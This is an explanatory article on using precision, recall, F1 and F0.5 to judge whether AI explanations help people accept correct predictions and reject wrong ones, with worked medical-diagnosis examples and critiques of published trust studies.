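# Using precision, recall and F1 to measure whether AI explanations lead people to trust correctly

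## Trust decisions and what explanations are meant to do for them

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. One reason to want such explanations is that someone who can see the grounds for a prediction should be better at deciding whether to trust it. Researchers can check whether an explanation has that effect by using precision, recall and F1, scores usually used to evaluate machine-learning classifiers.

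In one case from an experiment on chest X-rays, reproduced in Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI*, a 63-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a cough. An AI assistant reports pneumonia in the upper lobe of his right lung and draws a box around the area on the X-ray. The doctor has to accept or reject the diagnosis using the image, the patient's history and the AI's advice. The AI is right, but she has no way of knowing that. *Care to Explain* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) reports the experiment, in which physicians received a mixture of correct and incorrect advice from a simulated assistant. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians took part and each read eight X-rays.

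The doctor can check what the box surrounds. A cloudy patch of lung gives her a reason to accept the diagnosis, while healthy-looking tissue or the edge of the patient's shoulder gives her a reason to doubt it. A useful box makes her more likely to accept correct diagnoses and reject wrong ones.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of an AI prediction is information about why the system made that prediction, in terms a person can understand. Studies of trust use several kinds:

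- A saliency map colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the prediction. GradCAM is a common method for producing one.
- Feature importance gives each input, such as a word in a review or a figure in a loan application, a weight for its part in the prediction. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods.
- An example-based explanation puts similar cases with known answers next to the case at hand.
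- A natural-language argument gives reasons for the answer in ordinary prose.
- A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer.

Many of these explanations are post-hoc: a separate method constructs them after a complex model has made its prediction. The quality of an explanation may therefore not match the correctness of the prediction. *Fool Me Once* (2024), an experiment with textual and visual explanations in clinical decision support, found that explanations helped participants when the explanation's correctness matched the AI's. Participants did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many inaccuracies.

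An explanation can help with trust decisions only if it tends to look worse when the prediction is wrong. A method that explains every prediction equally convincingly doesn't help a doctor decide which predictions to reject, even if its explanations are clear and pleasant to read.

### Attitude, decision and reliance

Researchers use the word "trust" for several things. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later work on AI builds on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as a behaviour and connect it to trust with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

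Whether people use an automated system doesn't by itself show whether they trust it. Circumstances often prevent operators from using a system they trust and intend to use. They may have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Use also depends on self-confidence. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, cite a 1994 experiment in which operators left the automation off whenever they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

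The trust decision comes between the attitude and the behaviour. It is a person's yes-or-no choice about whether to accept one particular AI prediction. The doctor may think highly of the assistant in general but make a negative trust decision, rejecting its reading of this X-ray because the box is in the wrong place. She may also make a positive trust decision without fully relying on the assistant, for instance by accepting the reading but ordering a CT scan before she prescribes antibiotics.

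These distinctions tend to disappear in experiments, because participants usually only give an answer. The meaning of that answer depends on what the researchers asked. *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists could only agree or disagree with the prediction and the explanation together, so a radiologist who accepted the diagnosis but disliked the highlighting could not say so. Other researchers don't ask about trust and instead check whether the participant's final answer matches the AI's.

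Treating trust as a yes-or-no decision is also a simplification. Lee and See concede that reliance is often a matter of degree, and say they treat it as all-or-nothing to make the errors easier to discuss. Any score built on trust decisions simplifies in the same way, so a doctor who accepts a diagnosis with great misgivings counts the same as one who accepts it without a second thought.

### Appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust

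Lee and See open with accidents such as that of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, and so lost much of their benefit.

Lee and See compare a person's trust in a system with what the system can do. Trust is well calibrated when the two match. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and what they call distrust is trust that falls short of them. They add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust tracks capability from moment to moment, rather than only its long-run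 average.

Löfström (2023), in *On the Definition of Appropriate Trust*, applies these ideas to individual predictions. After comparing earlier definitions, she adopts a binary one, in which a person either trusts a prediction or does not. Appropriate trust means accepting correct predictions and rejecting incorrect ones. Overtrust is accepting an incorrect prediction, and undertrust is rejecting a correct one. She uses "misuse" and "disuse" as synonyms for overtrust and undertrust, whereas Lee and See use those words for the behaviour that misplaced trust leads to.

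Judging trust one decision at a time matters because trust can be right on average and still wrong for many individual patients. Suppose an AI makes 100 diagnoses and 80 are correct. A doctor who knows this figure, but not which diagnoses are wrong, might accept 80 of them at random. Her overall level of trust matches the system's accuracy exactly. On average, though, she accepts 64 of the correct diagnoses and 16 of the 20 incorrect ones. By Löfström's definition, she overtrusts when she accepts those 16 incorrect diagnoses and undertrusts when she rejects the other 16 correct ones. Lee and See's framework can also describe her problem, as a lack of resolution and temporal specificity, but a check of calibration alone would not reveal it.

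She lacks discrimination, the ability to trust correct predictions and distrust incorrect ones. Some evidence links getting these decisions right with better diagnoses. In a Japanese experiment, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians calibrated their trust correctly in 123 of 200 cases. Their own diagnosis was right in 54.5% of those cases, compared with 20.8% of the cases where they calibrated incorrectly. Easy cases could produce the same pattern, since a physician who recognises the disease will find it easier both to diagnose the patient and to judge the AI. The physicians in this group also did no better overall than the ten in the comparison group (41.5% correct against 46%, a difference that could be due to chance), so the exercise of calibrating trust did not by itself improve diagnoses.

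### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Much research on explanations has asked whether they increase trust. Visser and colleagues discuss the assumption that they do, which earlier work named the "explainability-trust hypothesis". They point out that it covers only half of what an explanation can do. An explanation can indicate that a prediction is right, but it can also reveal that a prediction is wrong, and then a successful explanation lowers trust.

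The evidence only partly supports the hypothesis that explanations increase trust. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and found mixed effects on trust. A review of research with clinicians, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reports that four of seven medical-imaging studies found a positive association between explanations and perceived trust. Even if all seven had, a hospital could not tell from that whether explanations would lead its doctors to catch more or fewer of the AI's mistakes.

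A chest X-ray experiment gives a reason to worry that local explanations can increase trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. Prinster and colleagues compared local explanations, such as a box on the patient's own X-ray, with global ones, which showed similar images from earlier cases. Physicians placed more of what the study calls simple trust in the local explanations, whether or not the advice was correct. The adjusted p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result would benefit from replication.

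Some study designs cannot detect this problem. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians diagnosed most accurately with annotated advice from an AI, but all the advice in the study was correct, so participants could only gain by accepting it. *Do as AI say* included inaccurate advice, and physicians' diagnoses were significantly worse when the advice was wrong, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

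Reducing trust is no better a goal than increasing it. A general warning about AI errors would reduce overtrust, but it would also lead doctors to reject more correct diagnoses. Lee and See give the right aim in their first design recommendation: "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

### The share of predictions a person follows

The same difficulty affects one of the simplest behavioural measures of trust. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, define trust as the percentage of cases in which a person follows the machine's prediction. Their participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, while a simple classifier reached 87%.

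Lai and Tan then varied what each group saw alongside the classifier's prediction. One group saw a heatmap that shaded the ten most heavily weighted words in the review, and another saw a random heatmap that shaded ten words regardless of weight. Participants with the real heatmap followed 78.7% of predictions, and those with the random one followed 73.4%. Both groups followed predictions significantly more often than participants who saw the prediction alone. The real heatmap increased agreement more than the random one, but much of the effect came from the mere presence of shading. Even telling participants that the machine was only 50% accurate made them follow it more often than telling them nothing about its accuracy.

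Whether they followed the right predictions is another matter. In all five groups that Lai and Tan examined, participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The group with the real heatmap was not one of them. (The group with the random heatmap was.)

The published percentages are enough to work out how the heatmap group divided its trust. Out of every 100 predictions, about 87 were correct and 13 incorrect. Participants followed 78.7 and gave the right answer 72.5 times. Since a review is either genuine or deceptive, they could be right in two ways, by following a correct prediction or by departing from an incorrect one. If they followed *x* of the incorrect predictions, their right answers come to

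(78.7 − *x*) + (13 − *x*) = 72.5,

which makes *x* equal to 9.6. They followed 9.6 of the 13 incorrect predictions, or 74%, and 69.1 of the 87 correct ones, or 79%. A reader told only that trust stood at 78.7% would never guess that the participants were following the machine's errors almost as readily as its successes.

The share of predictions a person follows fails as a score for appropriate trust. An always-trust user, a hypothetical person who accepts every prediction, gets a perfect 100% despite accepting every error. *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* gives an example with 100 predictions, half of them correct, in which a person who accepts exactly the 50 correct ones scores only 50%. The measure also cannot distinguish between people who behave very differently. If 80 of 100 predictions are correct, a person who accepts exactly those 80 and a person who accepts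 60 of them along with all 20 errors both score 80%.

Lai and Tan present the share as a description of how often people follow the machine, and they also break it down by correct and incorrect predictions. Following the machine more often was sensible in their task, because someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 74.6% for their best-performing group. When an AI is that much more accurate than the people using it, almost anything that gets them to accept more of its predictions will improve their results, even shading random words. The AI's higher accuracy is a reason to rely on it whether or not it comes with an explanation.

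Researchers should judge an explanation by whether it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones. To do that, they need to record each trust decision and whether the prediction was correct.

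## The four outcomes and how precision, recall and F1 are computed

A person either trusts a prediction or doesn't, and the prediction is either correct or incorrect, so every trust decision has one of four outcomes. *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* arranges them in a table:

| | Prediction correct | Prediction incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Person trusts it** | TT (trusted correct) | TF (trusted incorrect) |
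| **Person does not trust it** | UT (untrusted correct) | UF (untrusted incorrect) |

TT and UF count the decisions the person got right. TF counts cases of overtrust, and UT counts cases of undertrust.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of table a confusion matrix and normally use it to compare a classifier's output with the truth. In a trust study, the person takes the place of the classifier by sorting predictions into correct and incorrect ones. In the standard labels, TT then corresponds to true positives, TF to false positives, UT to false negatives and UF to true negatives.

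"Positive" therefore means that the AI was correct, whichever class it predicted. If an AI correctly reports that a patient's lungs are clear, a doctor who accepts the report adds one to TT, just as she would by accepting a correct report of pneumonia. If the patient does have pneumonia and the doctor accepts a report of clear lungs, she adds one to TF, which is a false positive in the trust table even though the AI's mistake was a false negative.

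Mixing up the two tables can give a very different precision. *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* used a model that detects COVID-19 pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model found 46 of 57 cases of the disease but also reported it in 127 patients who did not have it, so its precision as a disease detector was 46/173, or 0.27. But it was right about 536 of the 674 X-rays, because most patients did not have the disease and it usually classified them correctly. A doctor who accepted all 674 predictions would therefore have a precision of 0.80 in her trust decisions.

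### Precision and recall

Suppose an AI makes 100 diagnoses, of which 80 are correct. A doctor accepts 60 of the correct diagnoses and 5 of the 20 incorrect ones.

| | Diagnosis correct | Diagnosis incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor trusts it** | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| **Doctor does not trust it** | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Precision is the share of trusted predictions that were correct:

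precision = TT / (TT + TF) = 60 / 65 = 0.923

Recall is the share of correct predictions that the person trusted:

recall = TT / (TT + UT) = 60 / 80 = 0.75

The diagnoses this doctor accepts are right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for all of the AI's diagnoses. But she also rejects a quarter of the AI's correct diagnoses.

Precision falls when people overtrust, because each incorrect prediction they accept adds one to TF. Recall falls when they undertrust, because each correct prediction they reject counts toward UT instead of TT. Overtrust does not affect recall, because TF is not in the recall formula.

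Undertrust has some effect on precision. If the doctor accepted only 20 of the correct diagnoses, along with the same 5 incorrect ones, her precision would drop from 0.923 to 20/25, or 0.8. She would accept the same number of errors as before, but they would make up a larger share of the diagnoses she accepts. A fall in precision therefore doesn't prove that people have started to accept more errors. Looking at TF itself shows whether they have.

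### Precision and "false trust"

Some researchers report the complement of precision. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. They define false trust as the probability that an answer is incorrect, given that the person judged it correct. In terms of the four counts,

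false trust = TF / (TT + TF) = 1 − precision.

The doctor's false trust is 5/65, or 7.7%. This is easy to confuse with the share of the AI's errors that she accepted, which is 5/20, or 25%. Both rates count the same five mistakes, but the first divides them by all the AI answers she trusted and the second by all the answers the AI got wrong. Palod and colleagues also report the second rate, which they call "misjudgment".

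By the formula, false trust and precision should add up to 100%, but the published figures don't always do so. For people who saw arguments both for and against each answer, false trust was 40.9% and precision was 59.1%, which is exactly 100%. In the other four groups, the total is off by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Slight differences in which responses went into each calculation would explain this, and the gaps are too small to affect a comparison unless two groups have nearly equal scores.

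### F1 and the harmonic mean

Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone. A doctor who accepts only one of the AI's diagnoses has perfect precision if that diagnosis is correct, and a doctor who accepts all of them has perfect recall. F1 combines the two scores and is high only when both are high.

An ordinary average would not achieve this. The doctor who accepts one correct diagnosis out of 80 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.0125. Their average is 0.506, a respectable-looking score for somebody who has rejected 79 correct diagnoses. F1 uses the harmonic mean instead, which comes from averaging the reciprocals of the two scores and then taking the reciprocal of the result:

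F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

A very small score has a very large reciprocal, so F1 depends mostly on the lower of precision and recall. The same doctor gets an F1 of 0.025.

The formula becomes simpler in terms of the counts. The reciprocal of precision is (TT + TF)/TT and the reciprocal of recall is (TT + UT)/TT. Adding them and dividing 2 by the sum gives

F1 = 2TT / (2TT + TF + UT).

For the doctor who accepted 60 correct diagnoses and 5 incorrect ones, and rejected 20 correct ones, F1 is 120 / (120 + 5 + 20), or 0.828. F1 also equals TT divided by the average of two totals, the number of predictions the person trusted and the number that were correct. Here the totals are 65 and 80, which average 72.5, and 60 / 72.5 is again 0.828.

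Writing F1 this way also shows two of its assumptions. If TT stays the same, accepting one more error lowers the score as much as rejecting one more correct prediction. UF, the number of errors that the person caught, does not appear in the formula.

The F-measure, the family of scores that includes F1, also has critics outside research on trust. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) discusses the criticism and ends with alternatives.

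### Giving precision more weight

Treating the two mistakes as equally bad is often wrong. A doctor who accepts a false report of clear lungs may send a sick patient home, while one who rejects a true report may only lose some time on a second scan. F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives F1. Lower values give more weight to precision and higher values to recall. Palod and colleagues report F0.5 as relevant to settings where accepting an incorrect answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

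How much more becomes clear when the formula uses counts:

F0.5 = 1.25TT / (1.25TT + TF + 0.25UT)

F0.5 gives an accepted error four times the weight of a rejected correct prediction. The ratio is four rather than two because the formula squares β. For the doctor in the example, F0.5 is 75 / (75 + 5 + 5), or 0.882. This is higher than her F1 of 0.828 because her precision is better than her recall.

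The choice between F1 and F0.5 can determine which of two people or explanations scores higher. For example, a second doctor might see the same 100 diagnoses and accept 76 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First doctor** (accepts 60 correct, 5 incorrect) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.828 | 0.882 |
| **Second doctor** (accepts 76 correct, 15 incorrect) | 0.835 | 0.950 | 0.889 | 0.856 |

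The second doctor has a higher F1 but a lower F0.5 than the first. Researchers should therefore choose β before they see the results, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do in the setting they care about. If they chose it afterwards, they could choose which doctor scores higher.

### When a person trusts nothing

If a person rejects every prediction, TT and TF are both 0. Precision, the share of trusted predictions that were correct, is then 0/0, which is undefined. Recall is 0 as long as at least one of the AI's predictions was correct.

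F1 is also undefined when computed from precision and recall, because precision is undefined. Computing it from the counts instead gives 0/(0 + 0 + 80) = 0. An F1 of 0 is reasonable for someone who never accepts a correct prediction, but no value is an equally natural substitute for the undefined precision.

*Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* calls the scores "ill-defined" when a denominator is 0. Its hypothetical never-trust user sees 50 correct and 50 incorrect predictions and accepts one correct prediction, which avoids a zero denominator. This gives a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.04. The precision depends entirely on that one acceptance, and would have been 0 if the user had accepted one incorrect prediction instead.

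The same paper reports a precision of 0 for a real radiologist who accepted none of the 40 images that both participants saw. Two people who behave almost identically therefore get the highest and lowest possible precision. When a participant accepts no images, researchers should report precision as "undefined" and give the counts.

False trust has the same denominator, so it is also undefined for someone who judges every answer to be wrong. Palod and colleagues remark that this person would have the lowest false trust, which is inconsistent with their own formula. Their point still holds, since someone who accepted only one answer, which happened to be correct, would have a false trust of zero without having shown much ability to judge the AI.

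### Pooled scores and per-person scores

Most studies have several participants, and there are two common ways to turn their decisions into one score. Researchers can add up everyone's counts and apply the formulas once, or compute a score for each person and average the scores. The two methods can give different results.

Two people, Anna and Ben, each see ten predictions, eight of them correct. Anna accepts all eight correct predictions and neither of the incorrect ones. Ben accepts one correct prediction and one incorrect one.

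| | TT | TF | UT | UF | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| **Average of the two** | | | | | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| **Pooled** | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Pooling the decisions and averaging the two people's scores give the same recall because Anna and Ben saw the same number of correct predictions. The two methods give different precision because Anna accepted eight predictions and Ben accepted two, so 80% of the decisions used to compute pooled precision are hers. Part of this difference carries over to F1. Putting the average precision and average recall into the F1 formula gives a third F1 value, 0.64.

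Pooling gives more weight to people who trust the AI more often. That is appropriate for measuring how reliable acceptances are across the whole study, as a hospital might want to do for all the AI diagnoses its doctors sign off. Averaging per-person scores is better for describing how participants typically did, because it counts each of them equally. But the average is less stable when people make few decisions, since someone who accepts three predictions, for example, can only have a precision of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

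Averaging also brings back the problem of undefined scores. If a third person, Carla, sees the same kind of set and rejects everything, the pooled F1 drops from 0.69 to 18/34, or 0.53. The average of the three F1 scores is 0.40 if Carla's counts as 0, but it stays at 0.60 if the researchers leave her out because her precision is undefined. Leaving such people out removes the participants with the most severe undertrust, so an explanation that drove people to reject everything could look better.

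Published studies differ in whether they pool people's judgments or score each person separately. Palod and colleagues pool the judgments in each group, with 25 people making eight judgments each, while *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* gives separate scores for each radiologist. Before comparing F1 scores from two studies, a reader has to check which method each one used.

### Checking the formula behind the name

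The first version of *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems*, a 2024 preprint, swaps the formulas for precision and recall. The journal version of April 2026 corrects the definitions, but its discussion still confuses the two. It says that a person who trusts one correct prediction and nothing else has a recall of 1 and very low precision. By the paper's own definitions, that person has a precision of 1 and very low recall. The discussion makes the reverse mistake about a person who trusts everything. The scores for the paper's hypothetical users are labelled correctly, so they are more reliable than the text around them.

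Readers can check which measure a paper's formula computes, whatever the paper calls it, by applying the formula to a user who always trusts the AI. Recall must equal 1 for that user. They can also check the denominator, which includes accepted errors for precision and rejected correct predictions for recall.

Swapping the names of precision and recall does not change F1, which weights the two equally, but it can change F0.5. If someone swapped the first doctor's precision and recall in the F0.5 formula, her score would fall from 0.882 to 0.779. The lower number is her F2, which is meant for settings where undertrust is the more serious mistake.

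"Accuracy" needs the same care because in this field it can mean either the share of the AI's predictions that were correct or the share of a person's trust decisions that were right. For the first doctor, these shares are 80% and 75%. Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%. The accuracy figures they report for each group, between 53.8% and 60.4%, measure the participants' judgments.

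Recomputing a published score takes a minute and sometimes reveals a discrepancy. For people who saw the model's reasoning trace, Palod and colleagues report a precision of 57.9%, a recall of 76.0% and an F0.5 of 0.589, but that precision and recall give an F0.5 of 0.608. People who saw arguments for and against each answer have the highest published score, 0.606. With the recomputed score, the reasoning-trace group is ahead of them by 0.002, which is nearly a tie.

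## How the AI's accuracy affects the scores

The doctor who accepted 60 of 80 correct diagnoses and 5 of 20 incorrect ones has an F1 of 0.828. How good that score is depends on what she could have got without judging the diagnoses, which depends on how often the AI is right.

### What people score without judging anything

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. An always-trust user has a precision of *a*, because she accepts every prediction, and a recall of 1. Putting both into the F1 formula gives

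F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a*).

| AI accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 of an always-trust user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.974 |

Someone could also accept each prediction at random with probability *t*. On average she accepts the same share of correct and incorrect predictions, so her expected precision is still the AI's accuracy, *a*, and her expected recall is *t*. Her F1 is about 2*at* / (*a* + *t*). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a person who tosses a coin for each prediction scores about 0.62, and one who accepts 80% of them at random scores about 0.80.

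The random user's F1 rises as she accepts more predictions and is highest when she accepts them all. In *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, Flach and Kull show this for classifiers, whatever the share of positive cases, and conclude that the baseline to beat is a classifier that labels every case positive rather than one that guesses. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove the same for a classifier with no information about individual cases. In a trust study, a person who learns nothing from an explanation therefore gets her best F1 by accepting every prediction.

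### Why catching errors can lower F1

A user who trusted all 100 of the AI diagnoses the doctor saw would catch none of the AI's errors and still have an F1 of 0.889. The doctor scored lower, at 0.828, even though she caught three quarters of the errors. Splitting her rejections into two steps shows which ones lowered her score.

| | TT | TF | UT | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all 100 diagnoses | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.889 |
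| Reject 15 of the errors | 80 | 5 | 0 | 0.970 |
| Also reject 20 correct diagnoses | 60 | 5 | 20 | 0.828 |

F1 is TT divided by the average of the number trusted and the number correct, so each rejection lowers that average by 0.5. If the rejected prediction was correct, TT also falls by 1. The doctor's F1 started at 80/90. Her 35 rejections lowered the denominator by 17.5, and the 20 that were mistaken lowered the numerator by 20, leaving 60/72.5.

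For her score to stay at 0.889, the numerator could have fallen by only 0.889 × 17.5, or about 15.6. That is about 44% of the 35 diagnoses she rejected, so her rejections would have raised her score only if a smaller share of them had been correct. In fact, 20 of the 35, or 57%, were correct.

The 44% is half of 0.889. Lipton and colleagues derive a general rule of this kind: to maximise F1, accept a prediction whenever its probability of being correct is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 is never more than 1, the threshold is never more than 50%. A doctor who followed the rule would sometimes have to accept a diagnosis she thought was probably wrong.

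Flach and Kull point out that anyone whose precision or recall is below *a* has a lower F1 than the always-positive baseline. Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, 0.80, and the doctor's recall was 0.75. Even if she had caught all 20 of the AI's errors, her F1 would have been 0.857, still below the baseline.

The doctor still told correct diagnoses from wrong ones better than chance. Errors made up 43% of the diagnoses she rejected, compared with 20% of the whole set. A person who accepted 65 diagnoses at random, as many as she did, would on average accept 52 correct ones and have an F1 of 0.717, well below her 0.828. But F1 also rewards readiness to trust, which is greatest in a user who accepts every diagnosis.

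Real participants can also score lower on F1 than a user who always trusts the AI. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the AI's accuracy was 50%, so accepting every answer would have given an F1 of 0.667. The five groups of participants all scored lower, between 0.569 and 0.658. Yet every group judged more than half of the answers correctly. The group that saw the reasoning trace accepted 64.5% of answers and scored 0.658, whereas accepting the same share at random would give about 0.56.

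### The same behaviour with a better AI

The doctor accepted 75% of the correct diagnoses and 25% of the incorrect ones. If she kept to those rates with a more or less accurate AI, her scores would still change.

| AI accuracy | Doctor's precision | Doctor's F1 | Always-trust F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 0.80 | 0.923 | 0.828 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.983 | 0.851 | 0.974 |

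When the AI becomes more accurate, the user's F1 rises by 0.1, although she is no better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Her F1 starts above that of a user who always trusts the AI and ends well below it. The two scores are equal when the AI's accuracy is two thirds.

*Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* similarly compares three hypothetical users: a perfect user, who makes every trust decision correctly; an overtrusting user, who accepts every prediction; and a never-trust user, who accepts only one. The paper pairs them first with a model that gets 50 of 100 predictions right, then with a published classifier that sorts images of red blood cells into circular, elongated and other shapes, and that got 757 of 809 images right.

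| | F1, half-right model | F1, blood-cell classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect user** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Overtrusting user** | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| **Never-trust user** | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With the blood-cell classifier, a user who accepts all 52 errors gets an F1 score only 0.03 lower than one who accepts none of them. The overtrusting user's precision is still 0.94, so precision barely reveals the problem either. The paper acknowledges that the classifier's high accuracy hides the bad trust behaviour, and that the aggregate scores have "limited sensitivity" to pronounced overtrust. It recommends looking at the four counts, which show the 52 accepted errors directly, and calls for new summary measures.

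It also treats the fact that the scores respond to model performance as a strength, and suggests using them to compare machine-learning models with similar users. The overtrusting user is a good argument against that. She behaves the same way with both models, so the whole difference between 0.67 and 0.97 comes from the models' accuracy, which the researchers already knew.

F1 suits problems like web search, where most pages are irrelevant to any given search. Flach and Kull explain that it makes sense there to ignore the irrelevant pages that a search engine correctly leaves out. In trust studies, however, the positive cases are the AI's correct predictions, which are the majority for any AI worth using. The errors are the rare cases, and F1 gives no direct credit for rejecting them.

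### Reporting scores so that readers can interpret them

Researchers should not compare F1 scores across AI systems or test sets if the AI's accuracy differs. This applies within a single study too, for example when one group happens to see harder cases than another, or when a hospital compares its doctors' scores before and after an AI update.

Every F1 should appear next to the always-trust score for the same predictions, as in "F1 = 0.828 (always-trust: 0.889)", to prevent the most likely misreading. Adding the score for accepting predictions at random at the same rate, 0.717 for the doctor, shows whether a low F1 comes from trouble telling correct predictions from wrong ones or from reluctance to accept predictions.

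Precision is easier to interpret as a gain over *a*. The simplest way is to subtract, which gives the doctor 0.923 − 0.80 = 0.123. But an AI that is right 95% of the time leaves room for a difference of at most 0.05, so differences are also hard to compare across systems. Flach and Kull define a precision gain that takes account of the room available:

precision gain = (precision − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) × precision)

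This score is 0 for a user who always trusts the AI and 1 for someone who accepts no errors. For the doctor it is 0.123 / (0.2 × 0.923), or 0.667. The formula simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the share of errors accepted to the share of correct predictions accepted. For the doctor that is 1 − 0.25/0.75, which is 0.667 at any AI accuracy as long as those two shares don't change. Like precision, though, the score is perfect for someone who accepts a single correct prediction and nothing else, so it must be reported with recall.

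Another option is to work out what the scores would have been at an agreed accuracy. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this for classifiers by giving false positives a different weight. In the terms of a trust study, with a reference accuracy *a*₀,

adjusted precision = TT / (TT + *k* × TF), where *k* = *a*(1 − *a*₀) / (*a*₀(1 − *a*)).

Adjusting the doctor's results from an AI accuracy of 0.8 to 0.5 makes *k* equal to 4. Each of her 5 accepted errors then counts four times, because errors would be four times as common relative to correct diagnoses. Her adjusted precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and her recall stays at 0.75, so her adjusted F1 is also 0.75, compared with 0.667 for a user who always trusts the AI. The "skew-insensitive" F1 in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives the same 0.75 because it is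 equivalent to always using a reference accuracy of 0.5.

Siblini and colleagues found that on highly imbalanced data, using a reference ratio of one half could rank models quite differently from the original scores. They advise staying close to the real ratio to preserve what a score measures. In trust studies, the adjustment also assumes that people would accept the same share of correct predictions and the same share of errors if the AI's accuracy changed. That assumption is reasonable for a classifier with fixed settings but doubtful for a person.

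### Showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions

Some researchers avoid the adjustment by using a test set in which half the predictions are wrong. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four correct and four incorrect answers. They reasoned that if the AI were nearly perfect, people who trusted everything would usually be right, and every type of explanation would appear to work. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 participants also saw four answers of each kind, and the researchers didn't tell them that half were wrong.

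A balanced set makes better use of participants' time. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person has to judge 80 of its predictions, on average, to see four errors. If half the predictions are wrong, eight are enough. A user who always trusts the AI also gets a lower F1 on a balanced set, 0.667, which leaves more room for a useful explanation to show an effect. But that user can still outscore people who are modestly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as the scores from Palod and colleagues show.

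A balanced test doesn't reflect how often the AI is right in actual use, so its precision is a poor guide to how far a hospital could rely on the diagnoses its doctors accept. For the doctor in the example, 25% of accepted diagnoses would be wrong in a balanced test, compared with 7.7% when the AI is right 80% of the time and 1.7% when it is right 95% of the time. These figures assume that she would behave the same way at all three levels of accuracy.

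There is good evidence that people adapt to how reliable a system is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. Participants got feedback after each mission. Some saw a display with part of the aid's reasoning, and others saw a fuller display that also showed how the aid calculated its scores. With the less reliable aid, people were more likely to reject correct advice, and the fuller display eliminated that increase. With the more reliable aid, they were more likely to accept incorrect advice, and the fuller display did not help.

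This is a serious problem for balanced tests. An explanation may do well when errors are frequent and people are wary, but fail to prevent overtrust in a system that is nearly always right. Both displays in this experiment explained something, and the experiment used an accuracy of 65% rather than the 50% of a balanced set, so the result doesn't show how large the problem would be in a balanced study of explanations.

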